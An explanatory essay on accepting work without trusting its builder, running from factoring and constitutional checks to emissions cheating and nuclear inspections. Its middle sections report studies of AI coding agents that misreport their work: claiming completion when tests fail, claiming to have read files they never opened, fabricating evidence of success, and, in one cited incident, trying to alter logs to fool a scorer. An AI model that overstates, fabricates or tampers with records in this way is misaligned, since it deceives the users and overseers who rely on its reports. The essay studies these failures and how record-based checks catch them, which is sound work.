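# Verification that does not depend on trusting the builder

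## What does it mean to verify work without trusting its builder?

Verification without trust in the builder is the design principle that accepting a piece of work should not depend on the good character of whoever produced it. Versions of it appear in computer science, auditing, regulation, elections and science, mostly under other names. An auditor follows it when she asks the bank for a company's cash balance instead of copying the company's own figure. A customer who pays for a car repair because the mechanic seems honest is relying on the mechanic's character instead.

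Work should be accepted only if it passes a test that bad work would fail, no matter who handed it in. This does not imply that builders are usually dishonest, and character can still matter in choosing whom to hire, because honest and skilful people do better work.

The *builder* is the person, company, program or AI system that produces the work. The *checker* is whoever or whatever decides whether to accept it. A *self-report* is the builder's statement about what it did or whether the work is correct. The *specification* is the statement of what the work is supposed to do, and the checker judges the work against it.

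### Factoring 8,051

In a high-school contest, the mathematician Carl Pomerance had five minutes to write 8,051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. He tells the story in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), in a passage that Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020) reprints. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, switched too late to trying divisors one after another, and missed the problem. The trick was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always factors, so 8,051 = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

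As a boy, Pomerance, who later lectured on factoring, failed to find the factors of 8,051. Checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. 83 × 100 is 8,300, and subtracting 3 × 83 = 249 leaves 8,051. The result is the same whether the factors came from Pomerance, a student who copied them from a neighbour, a program full of bugs or a liar.

The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows with the size of the number. In the 1870s, according to the University of Maryland's *Jevons' Number*, the economist William Stanley Jevons thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. They are 89,681 and 96,079, and a reader with a pencil can confirm this in a few minutes by multiplying them.

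Now suppose a builder reports, correctly, that 8,053 is prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and 8,053 divides it. The claim alone gives the checker no factors to multiply. To verify it without help, the checker has to divide 8,053 by each of the twenty-four primes up to 89, which amounts to doing the builder's job again. A builder can make even a claim of primality quick to check by attaching extra output, called a *certificate*. A checker with no certificate and no time for the divisions has only the builder's self-report.

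Even here, careful checking can't make up for a specification that leaves out something the customer cared about. If the job is to find two whole numbers whose product is 8,051, the checker must accept 1 × 8,051. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 rules that answer out. If the customer wanted *prime* factors, the checker also has to confirm that 83 and 97 are prime, because multiplying them doesn't establish that.

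A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a known small probability. Multiplying in full is sound, but so is rejecting every claim. A useful checker must therefore also be *complete*, meaning that it accepts every true claim that comes with proper evidence.

Soundness in turn depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the checker's verdict to be right. For 83 × 97, the trusted base includes the rules of arithmetic, the checker's care or calculator, and the slip of paper that shows which number the contest set. These parts are called "trusted" because their failure can make the verdict wrong, whether or not they deserve confidence. Verifying work without trusting its builder means keeping the builder out of the trusted base.

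### Error, reward and deceit

Builders can be unreliable for at least three reasons. They may make mistakes. They may be rewarded for looking successful; for example, a student who earns a mark for every filled-in answer will fill in every answer, without meaning to fool anybody. Or they may try to deceive the checker with a claim they know is false. A wrong factorisation looks the same on paper in all three cases.

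The difference matters a good deal for a weak checker. Casting out nines, an old shortcut for testing a multiplication, replaces each number with its remainder on division by 9 (adding up the digits gives this quickly) and compares the remainders. The claim that 83 × 97 = 8,051 passes because 83 leaves 2, 97 leaves 7, and 2 × 7 is 14, which leaves 5, as does 8,051. The test takes a few seconds and would catch eight out of nine wrong answers if they fell evenly across the possible remainders.

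However, casting out nines misses every slip in which somebody swaps two digits. The false claim 83 × 97 = 8,015 passes because 8,015 has the same digits as the right answer, 8,051. A cheat who knows the test can beat it every time by choosing a false product that differs from the true one by a multiple of 9. So anyone who relies on this test instead of multiplying in full needs to know what sort of builder they are dealing with.

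Computer scientists define soundness without assuming that the prover is honest. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier. Soundness means that *no* prover, even one that ignores the rules of the exchange, can get a false statement accepted except with small probability. This also protects against builders who are careless or chasing a reward, because a deceiver could submit on purpose anything they might submit by accident or under pressure.

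The reason for a failure still matters for other decisions, such as whether a manager should retrain someone, change the bonus scheme or call the police. But the checker can reject the work without knowing the reason, which helps because motives are hard to establish. However, checks that hold against deceit usually take more work than checks that catch slips, just as full multiplication takes more work than adding digits. They also test only the claims that a builder submits, so a builder who withholds an unwelcome result gives a sound checker no false claim to reject.

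### True in politics, false in fact

Verifying work without trusting its builder need not be an accusation, but it can sound like one because the word "distrust" covers two attitudes. As a belief, distrust is a judgement about a particular person, based on evidence about them, and it can be mistaken or unfair. As a design assumption, it is a decision about what a system must withstand. A shop owner can make that decision without judging her staff, as when she gives her most loyal cashier a till that records every sale.

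In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the philosopher David Hume reports an established maxim among political writers that whoever designs a constitution ought to suppose every man a knave, with no aim except private interest. Otherwise citizens have no security but the good will of their rulers, which on this view is no security at all. Hume calls the maxim just, but finds it somewhat strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact".

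His explanation is based on how people behave in groups. Honour restrains people in private life, but a man who acts with a party can count on its approval for whatever serves its interest, and he soon learns to despise what opponents say about him. Voting makes this worse, because if self-interest moves only the majority of an assembly, the whole assembly acts as if none of its members cared about the public. A constitution therefore has to deal with a body that can behave like a knave even when many of its members are decent.

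This is a better argument about parliaments, companies and committees than about a craftsman working alone, who has no party to applaud him and no majority to outvote his conscience. For the lone builder the case has to rest on ignorance: the checker usually cannot tell an honest builder from a dishonest one, or a careful one from a careless one, by looking at what they hand in. (Whether institutions designed for knaves also make people more knavish is a further question.)

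Hume's own example doesn't fully fit his maxim, because it relies partly on good will. The House of Commons of his day held the power to grant money, and he thought it could have taken over the rest of the constitution one piece at a time. He credits its restraint partly to self-interest, since members wanted the offices the Crown could give away, and partly to help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

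He also saw why a system that relies on character is hard to adjust. One person held the Crown's power, and kings and ministers differ in ambition, capacity and courage. The same amount of power may be too much in one person's hands and too little in another's, so nobody could set the right amount in advance.

Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the knave maxim from Hume, and similar reasoning shaped the case for the American constitution. James Madison gave that reasoning its best-known form in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of 6 February 1788: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Madison thought the main control on a government was its dependence on the people, but that experience had shown a need for "auxiliary precautions" as well. He proposed giving the members of each branch both the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, so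 that rival interests would make up for the lack of better motives.

Madison argued that members of one branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and that they should not depend on another branch for their pay. If the legislature controls a judge's salary, he thought, the judge's independence in everything else is nominal. He also wanted the two houses of the legislature to be elected in different ways and to act on different principles. These provisions come close to what independence means for any checker, which is that the builder cannot influence it and that the checker and the builder do not fail for the same reason.

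Madison was willing to make an exception for judges. Because they need unusual qualifications, he would choose the method of appointment that best secures those, and he expected permanent tenure to end any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

No procedure can reliably judge a minister's conduct in the way that multiplying 83 by 97 verifies their product, so Madison relied instead on people with a reason to object. This is much weaker than a sound checker, because rivals can make a deal with each other, share a blind spot, or lose interest.

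### The same assumption in engineering

The assumption appears in cryptography by 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long campaign. One was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and the correspondents can change it whenever they like. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) pairs this requirement with a later maxim, "the enemy knows the system", from Claude Shannon, who gave cryptography a theoretical basis.

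Kerckhoffs's requirement did not depend on suspecting the staff. He wrote that one need not imagine phantoms or doubt the integrity of junior employees to see that a secret codebook in too many hands is at risk in every engagement that any of its holders enters. Cedarville University's *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as ways in which such systems reach an enemy. A designer who assumes that the enemy has the system is prepared for both mistakes and betrayal. Kerckhoffs was writing about secrecy rather than about accepting or rejecting work, but his method carries over. He reduced what the army had to rely on from the conduct of everyone who ever held the codebook to one small secret that is easy to replace.

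Zero-trust networking withholds trust even from an organisation's own computers. Organisations traditionally checked users at the edge of the network and gave them broad access once inside, so an attacker who got past the edge could move around freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises designers to assume an attacker is already present and to trust the organisation's own network no more than any other. Users and devices must be approved for each resource in every session, and they get only the access the task needs.

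The guide illustrates the problem with an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area and not checked again. The remedy is to make such areas as small as possible. The name "zero trust" is a slight overstatement, because the components that grant and refuse access must still be trusted. Rose and colleagues list subversion of that decision process among the threats.

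### What changes when the builder's word no longer counts

Removing the need to trust the builder changes a system's architecture, the incentives of the people involved, and what counts as evidence.

In this kind of verification, a checker that the builder cannot alter, appoint or pay decides whether to accept the work. Designers try to keep the checker small enough for someone to inspect thoroughly. This approach works well when checking is much easier than building. In a factoring contest, for example, a judge can check an answer by multiplying the factors, without understanding how anyone found them. The judge can therefore take answers from strangers, or from a program that nobody understands.

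A checker who doesn't trust the builder needs evidence that would come out differently if the claim were false. The pair "83 and 97" is evidence of this kind. "I went over it twice" is much weaker, because a careless or lying builder can write the same sentence. Honest builders also have to deliver their work in a form that somebody else can check, and a correct result will sometimes be rejected because its builder has no way to show that it is correct.

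Students could win by bluffing if the contest took them at their word, but when a marker multiplies their factors to check the answer, they have to find the real ones. The marker also needs an incentive to check. One who earns a flat fee per script, or who got the job from the students' parents, has a reason to stop multiplying. Madison's rules about appointments and salaries were meant to prevent much the same problem.

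## How much does a builder's own report prove?

A builder who writes "I went over it twice" gives the checker some evidence, because careful builders write that sentence more often than careless ones. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a student writes "checked" on every answer, right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the word carries no information. If a builder claims to have factored 8,051 and gives two factors that multiply to it, the ratio is infinite, because wrong factors never multiply to 8,051.

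The ratio determines how far a belief should move. The checker turns her starting probability (the *prior*) into odds, multiplies by the ratio, and turns the result back into a probability:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A prior of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Reaching 95% would take a ratio of 19.

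### What "done" is worth from a coding agent

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives the figures needed for this calculation for AI coding agents, programs built on language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision. The study tested nine models on 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent keeps building on its own code. One step might be to update an interpreter from version 5.3 of the Lua programming language to version 5.4. The agent had two to four hours per step and could stop when it considered the work finished. Tests mostly hidden from the agent then determined whether the step passed.

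Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 of the agents' final reports. A language model sorted the reports without knowing which agent wrote them or whether the step had passed. Agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of passed steps and in 52% of failed ones.

| Final report | Passed steps | Failed steps | Likelihood ratio | A 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports completion, names no shortcoming | 73% | 52% | 1.4 | 58% |
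| Anything else | 27% | 48% | 0.56 | 36% |

A prior of 50% is generous, because the agents passed only 35% of steps. Starting from 35%, a clean report raises the probability of success to 43%. This agrees with the direct count, in which 57% of steps with a clean report still failed the tests. The sampling error on each share is about three percentage points either way, so the true ratio could be roughly 1.3 to 1.6, which is weak evidence even at the upper end.

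Nine independent reports of this strength would raise a 50% prior above 95%. Nine reports from one agent would not, because an agent that has misread the instructions will probably misread them every time.

Some agents' reports are stronger evidence than others'. Of the steps that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as clean, 26% failed the tests, compared with 43% of all its steps, so a clean report multiplied the odds that a step had passed by just over 2. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, which implies a factor between 1.3 and 1.4. A customer could use such a track record to decide how much to trust each builder's reports. But she can compile the record only by checking work independently, and it may not apply to a different kind of job.

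This does not show that the agents were lying. In one family of tasks, they had to make a software library faster without changing its output. In 88% of the steps that fell short, the output was correct but the code was no faster than a reference solution. An agent that called such a step complete may have been wrong only about how fast the code had to be.

Agents also tended to check their work against their own expectations. One agent built a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of *floats* (boxes that text flows around) wrong. Two of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. Tests that an agent writes for itself don't solve this problem, because if the agent misreads the instructions, it will write tests based on the same misreading and its incorrect work will pass.

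In other runs the agent had the evidence and dismissed it. One agent was converting a program from an old version of Python. Its type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched data, flagged 11 methods, but the agent judged them acceptable.

### Why an admission can prove more than a claim of success

If the prior probability that a step passes is 50%, a clean report raises it to 58% and anything else lowers it to 36%. "Anything else" includes reports where the agent named a specific defect and stopped anyway (26% of failed steps), reports that blamed the time limit (3%), and cases with no final report (19%). Zeng and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for passed steps, so the likelihood ratio for explicit admissions alone is unknown.

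The asymmetry is partly arithmetic. Before reading the report, the customer cannot expect it to move her belief in a particular direction, or she should have moved it already. The possible shifts, weighted by how often each occurs, must therefore cancel out. With a 50% prior, she gets a clean report 62.5% of the time, which raises her belief by 8.4 points, and something else 37.5% of the time, which lowers it by 14 points. Weighted by frequency, each shift comes to 5.25 points. When agents report success most of the time, each such report can move her belief only a little, and the rarer kind has to move it further.

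*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, so their reports had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and gave no evidence that the task had succeeded.

Motive also contributes to the asymmetry, because a builder who wants the work accepted gains by claiming success and loses by admitting failure. Builders with good work have little reason to report defects, so most reports of defects come from builders whose work is defective.

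A builder's admissions about unfinished work can be unreliable. A contractor paid by the hour may exaggerate what remains to be done, and if an agent hedges every report, good or bad, its admissions are as uninformative as AppWorld's automatic "success". A manager who rewards builders only for avoiding false claims may well get vague reports, because builders can avoid false claims by saying very little.

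### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed sender chooses a message, and a receiver who knows the sender's interests then chooses an action.

Here is their best-known example, recast with a builder and a customer. The quality of the work is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the builder knows the quality. The customer wants her reliance on the work to be equal to its quality, and the builder wants her reliance to be 0.1 higher.

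The customer cannot rely on exact reports when there is even this small conflict. If she took them at face value, a builder whose work had quality 0.5 would report 0.6. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would report 0.7.

Builders will still report truthfully if the words are less precise. Suppose they say "poor" when quality is below 0.3 and "good" when it is above. The customer chooses the middle of the range she is told, which is 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good". A builder whose work is exactly 0.3 would like her to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. Builders below 0.3 prefer to say "poor" and those above it prefer to say "good", so they use both words truthfully out of self-interest, even though nobody checks.

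If *b* is the amount by which the builder wants the customer to over-rely, the border between "poor" and "good" lies at 1/2 − 2*b*. The border falls as *b* grows and reaches zero when *b* is 1/4, at which point every builder says "good" and the customer learns nothing. More generally, a scale of *N* grades is stable only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. This allows at most two grades when *b* is 0.1 and seven when *b* is 0.01.

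The example also shows that an admission is more informative than a boast. "Poor" narrows the quality down to a range 0.3 wide, while "good" leaves a range 0.7 wide, because the builder has a reason to overstate the quality but not to understate it.

The model assumes a sender who knows the quality and pursues an aim, so it fits a contractor better than an agent that has misread its instructions. Training that rewards reported success could produce the same pattern whether or not AI agents want approval in any ordinary sense. The model also assumes that false statements carry no penalty, so it no longer applies once they can damage the sender's reputation or lead to a fine. Some philosophers argue that knowledge itself requires trust, so some reliance on other people's word may be unavoidable. But when a false report carries no penalty and its author benefits from being believed, the customer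 should expect it to give a rough indication of quality at best.

### Claiming to have read every file

Whether an agent opened a file is a matter of fact, even if people could disagree about whether its work is complete. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a test called OverclaimBench on this distinction in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service with 100 files or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Every commercial model could take in all the files for any one job at once. They asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, and did not encourage them to cut corners or conceal anything.

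Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that one model refused three jobs, which left 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues compared each agent's report with the log of its actions. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. The agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, even by this lenient standard.

Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have read everything, and another 27.5% ended with no mention of the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs (the figures are rounded). The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full.

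Other reports misled without containing a false sentence. In a software release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, so checking the sentence for accuracy would not have revealed that the agent had never opened 85 of the files. An agent can compile a file without reading it.

Smyth and colleagues did not classify the claims made in complete runs, so their counts give only an upper bound on the likelihood ratio for an explicit claim of completeness. If every agent that read all the files had said so, the ratio would be 1 divided by 0.528, or about 1.9. There were 366 complete runs and 409 false claims of completeness, so at least 53% of all such claims in the experiment were false.

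Because of these gaps, agents missed defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files before the runs, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. The extra misses came from the unread material that the claim concealed, not from the claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 2% of the time when they had not.

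Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more of the defects, 76.8%. Some of this is probably due to the proof review, where admissions were common and the defects were hard to spot. Still, a customer who reads an admission knows that she needs another review, which she wouldn't learn from a false claim of completeness.

Agents that did better work did not report on it more honestly. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to delegate parts of the review to helper agents or forbade it from doing so. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%.

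These percentages come from five demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the jobs mainly by testing them on a Claude Opus model. The figures also do not show intent, because a false claim counts the same whether the agent lost track of what it had read or made the claim up.

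### Reports that developers received

Evidence from everyday programming is messier. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass to remove those that the conversation didn't support. Of the remaining 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work.

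That figure is a share of complaints, not of all reports, so it leaves out accurate reports and false ones that nobody noticed. Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of these episodes while the overall rate of episodes fell. These trends don't establish that agents misreport more often than before, because other kinds of failure may have declined faster.

Measuring how often reports contain unreliable claims requires a sample chosen regardless of whether anyone complained. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew such a sample from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that also supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data. They compared 435 reports with the preceding conversation and action log. They found at least one "unfaithful" claim, meaning one that the record contradicted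 or did not support, in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

Yang and colleagues say the 37% rate applies to their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection. The sessions come from developers who work in public and agreed to have them logged, so the rate inside companies could be quite different. A report can also contain one unsupported claim and be right about everything else, so 37% is not the share of work that failed.

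To find out what goes wrong in such reports, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims, each of which a user had challenged and the agent had admitted was wrong. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". The tests and the push were real, but the agent had pushed to the wrong repository, and the change the user had asked for was still missing.

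The remaining claims fell into three smaller groups, with some overlap. Agents misreported what they had observed (13.3%). For example, after creating four new tasks, one agent announced 14 pending tasks when the folder held ten. Agents also stated causes or technical rules that the evidence did not establish (12.4%), and applied evidence to the wrong thing (8.3%), as when one called a new fix "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

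Most of these reports contained real work, which makes them harder to dismiss than pure invention. A reader who spot-checks the tests in the first example will find that all 225 passed. Users must have noticed every error in this set, so subtler kinds may be under-represented. Clearing up each problem took the user 4.3 more messages on average.

### Success invented after the work has failed

Agents sometimes fake evidence as well as overstating the result. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A language model drafted labels for every run, and two human annotators reviewed and finalised them. In 26% of the runs, the agent fabricated success, meaning it claimed a result and supported it with fake evidence.

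For each run, the annotators marked the point after which the agent never got back on course. When agents fabricated, they began at that point or later in 84% of cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not its cause. This is plausible, but the timing partly follows from how the point was defined. An agent that turns to fabrication has usually stopped repairing the fault, so the two moments will tend to coincide.

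Many failing agents didn't know they had made an error, so they had nothing to hide. The decisive error typically came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed without any message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place before finding out at step 23. If it had reported success at step 20, the report would have been an honest mistake.

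The models in these runs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and newer ones may fabricate more or less often. The pattern still suggests that a builder's claim of success deserves the least weight when it follows a long struggle with the task.

### Checking the report against a record

An obvious remedy for weak evidence in a report is to have another language model judge it. Advani tried this on simulated customer-service jobs, where an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database held no record of one. He calls this *false success*. It accounted for 45% of failures in the airline jobs and 47% in the retail jobs. In AppWorld, it accounted for 75.8% of the failures where the agent explicitly recorded either success or failure.

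Advani gave whole conversations to five judging models under five sets of instructions and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge's score was how often it found a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges rated a task as more complete when the agent used confident closing language, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

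A simple program that counts words and short phrases did better, scoring 0.83 on the customer-service jobs, but it had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same benchmark. It would probably catch accidental errors better than deliberate cheating, since an agent that knew which phrases counted against it could avoid them.

Yang and colleagues had much more success with a detector that checks each claim in a report against the log of the agent's actions. Across 2,356 claims, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful ones and about 2% of the faithful ones. An unfaithful claim was therefore roughly 39 times as likely to be flagged as a faithful one. This likelihood ratio was about 14 when they simply asked the same underlying model to find unfaithful claims and let it search the log.

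Advani's judges were older and had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, while Yang and colleagues' detector has the easier job of deciding whether a record supports a sentence. The two results therefore don't establish that language models have gone from bad judges to good ones. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. The detector can confirm that a test ran and passed without establishing that the test covered what the customer needed.

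False success was much rarer in Advani's telecom jobs, at 3% of failures. In those jobs, a simulated customer could also act on the system and see its state, so the agent was not the only source of information about what had happened. That may explain the lower rate, but the evidence rests on 15 cases in a single kind of job, and telecom may differ from airlines and retail in other ways.

A log also helps only if the agent cannot tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident where OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some agents expected the test's scorer to read their logs and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked actions. The check depends on the log being accurate, so something other than the agent has to write it.

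## What happened when regulators and readers relied on self-reports?

A customer who doubts a coding agent's report can compare it with a log of what the agent did, but regulators and readers of scientific papers often have no such record. They take the builder's statement, add some check of their own, and accept the work if they find no problems. This fails when the check misses something important, and regulators have missed things as large as a uranium-enrichment programme.

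### Emissions software that recognised the test

Manufacturers that want to sell cars in the United States must show that the exhaust meets federal limits, including one on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. They run most of the tests themselves. According to ICCT (2015), a white paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation, US regulators repeated the tests on about 15% of vehicles. European regulators ran no such checks before approving a model.

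Manufacturers and US regulators tested cars the same way, on rollers in a laboratory, with a driver following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test and turned them down on the road. A regulator who carefully repeated the test would have got the same clean result as Volkswagen. Because a clean car and a dirty car with this software both pass, a pass is almost no evidence of which one was tested (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

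Under a contract from the ICCT, Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. They fitted the cars with portable equipment, drove them on varied routes in California, and took one on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. According to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, two of the cars, both Volkswagens, were also tested on rollers in the laboratory at California's air-pollution regulator. Both met the standard there.

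WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed within the limit for most of its driving, which made it hard to argue that real roads are too demanding for any diesel. The routes worked as a held-out test because Volkswagen couldn't see them in advance and its software couldn't recognise them.

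The measurements showed that the cars polluted too much, but not why. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a repair that left much of the excess pollution. Federal and Californian regulators had the power to force an admission, which a university team with a good measurement did not. They refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation, and the company admitted to the software in September 2015.

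Luck also played a major role, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), who credits the Californian regulator with having "carried the torch" after the university's investigation. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the team proposed a budget of about $193,662 and received about $69,387. Volkswagen later acknowledged that some 11 million cars worldwide carried the software.

### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

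The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. The manufacturer continues to pay these employees while they act for the FAA.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. The FAA approved the design in 2017. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

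The FAA then chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from several countries, which published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS because it knew too little about what the software did and had only "limited involvement". Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who held delegated authority.

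Boeing withheld a simulator result from the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and he described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react to such a failure within four seconds. The staff also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees with delegated authority reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

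Volkswagen's regulators had a misleading test result. The FAA could legally demand almost anything from Boeing, but Boeing employees largely determined which facts reached the agency, and the agency knew too little about MCAS to ask the right questions.

It is less clear whether delegation itself was the mistake. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel as writing that, with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". This is plausible, since the FAA delegated work on earlier airliners that flew safely for decades. But adequate oversight is hard to provide, because the agency needs enough expertise to notice when a delegate has left something out, and it delegates because it is short of experts. On the MAX, the panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists", according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international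 experts*.

The panel's evidence has limits. Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet Anti-Stall System* (2019) notes that the panel did not require its members to agree, so a minority may have held some of the views in its report. The panel also did not describe in detail how the FAA decided to approve the aircraft. FAA staff sat on the panel, although experts from nine foreign and international regulators could object if those staff were too lenient toward their employer.

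Delegation continued after the scandal under stricter rules. A law of December 2020 required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer picks for this role and penalised managers who interfere with their work. In 2019 the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. These certificates confirm that a finished plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing's staff issue some of them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Issuing these certificates is a narrower job than judging whether the design is safe, which is where the MCAS certification failed. The alternation could also be informative, because the FAA can compare the defects each group finds.

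### What Iraq left off its list

A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire any. It declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declaration. They can ask whether it is *correct* (the listed material is where the government says it is) and *complete* (the government has left nothing out).

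Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on checking the nuclear material that countries declared and did little to look for undeclared material. Their agreements with governments covered all of a country's nuclear material, so this restriction came more from habit and politics than from law. After the Gulf War, the IAEA's governing board confirmed that the agency already had the right and the duty to verify that countries had declared all their material.

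Iraq shows how well the first kind of check could work while the second was missing. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel that it had declared. It planned to recover the uranium by April 1991, but coalition air raids stopped the work in January. An IAEA document from 1995 calls the plan a "blatant and readily detectable violation", because inspectors regularly checked that fuel.

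Iraq also had an enrichment programme that it had never declared. According to a history of the programme at exportcontrols.info, written by an expert who took part in the inspections, Iraq expected it to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. Even an accurate count of the declared fuel would never have revealed the programme.

Iraq's defeat in war exposed its nuclear-weapons programme, but inspectors can rarely count on such a defeat. The UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons work and gave inspectors far wider access than they normally have. According to an IAEA account of the first inspections, the press had speculated for years about secret activities, but the agency had no hard information. Its early leads came from national governments. Even after the inspections began, Iraq continued to conceal its work, as British delegates complained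 at the IAEA general conference that year.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement meant to make such discoveries possible in peacetime. A government that accepts it has to declare more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared uranium. They compare all this with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments.

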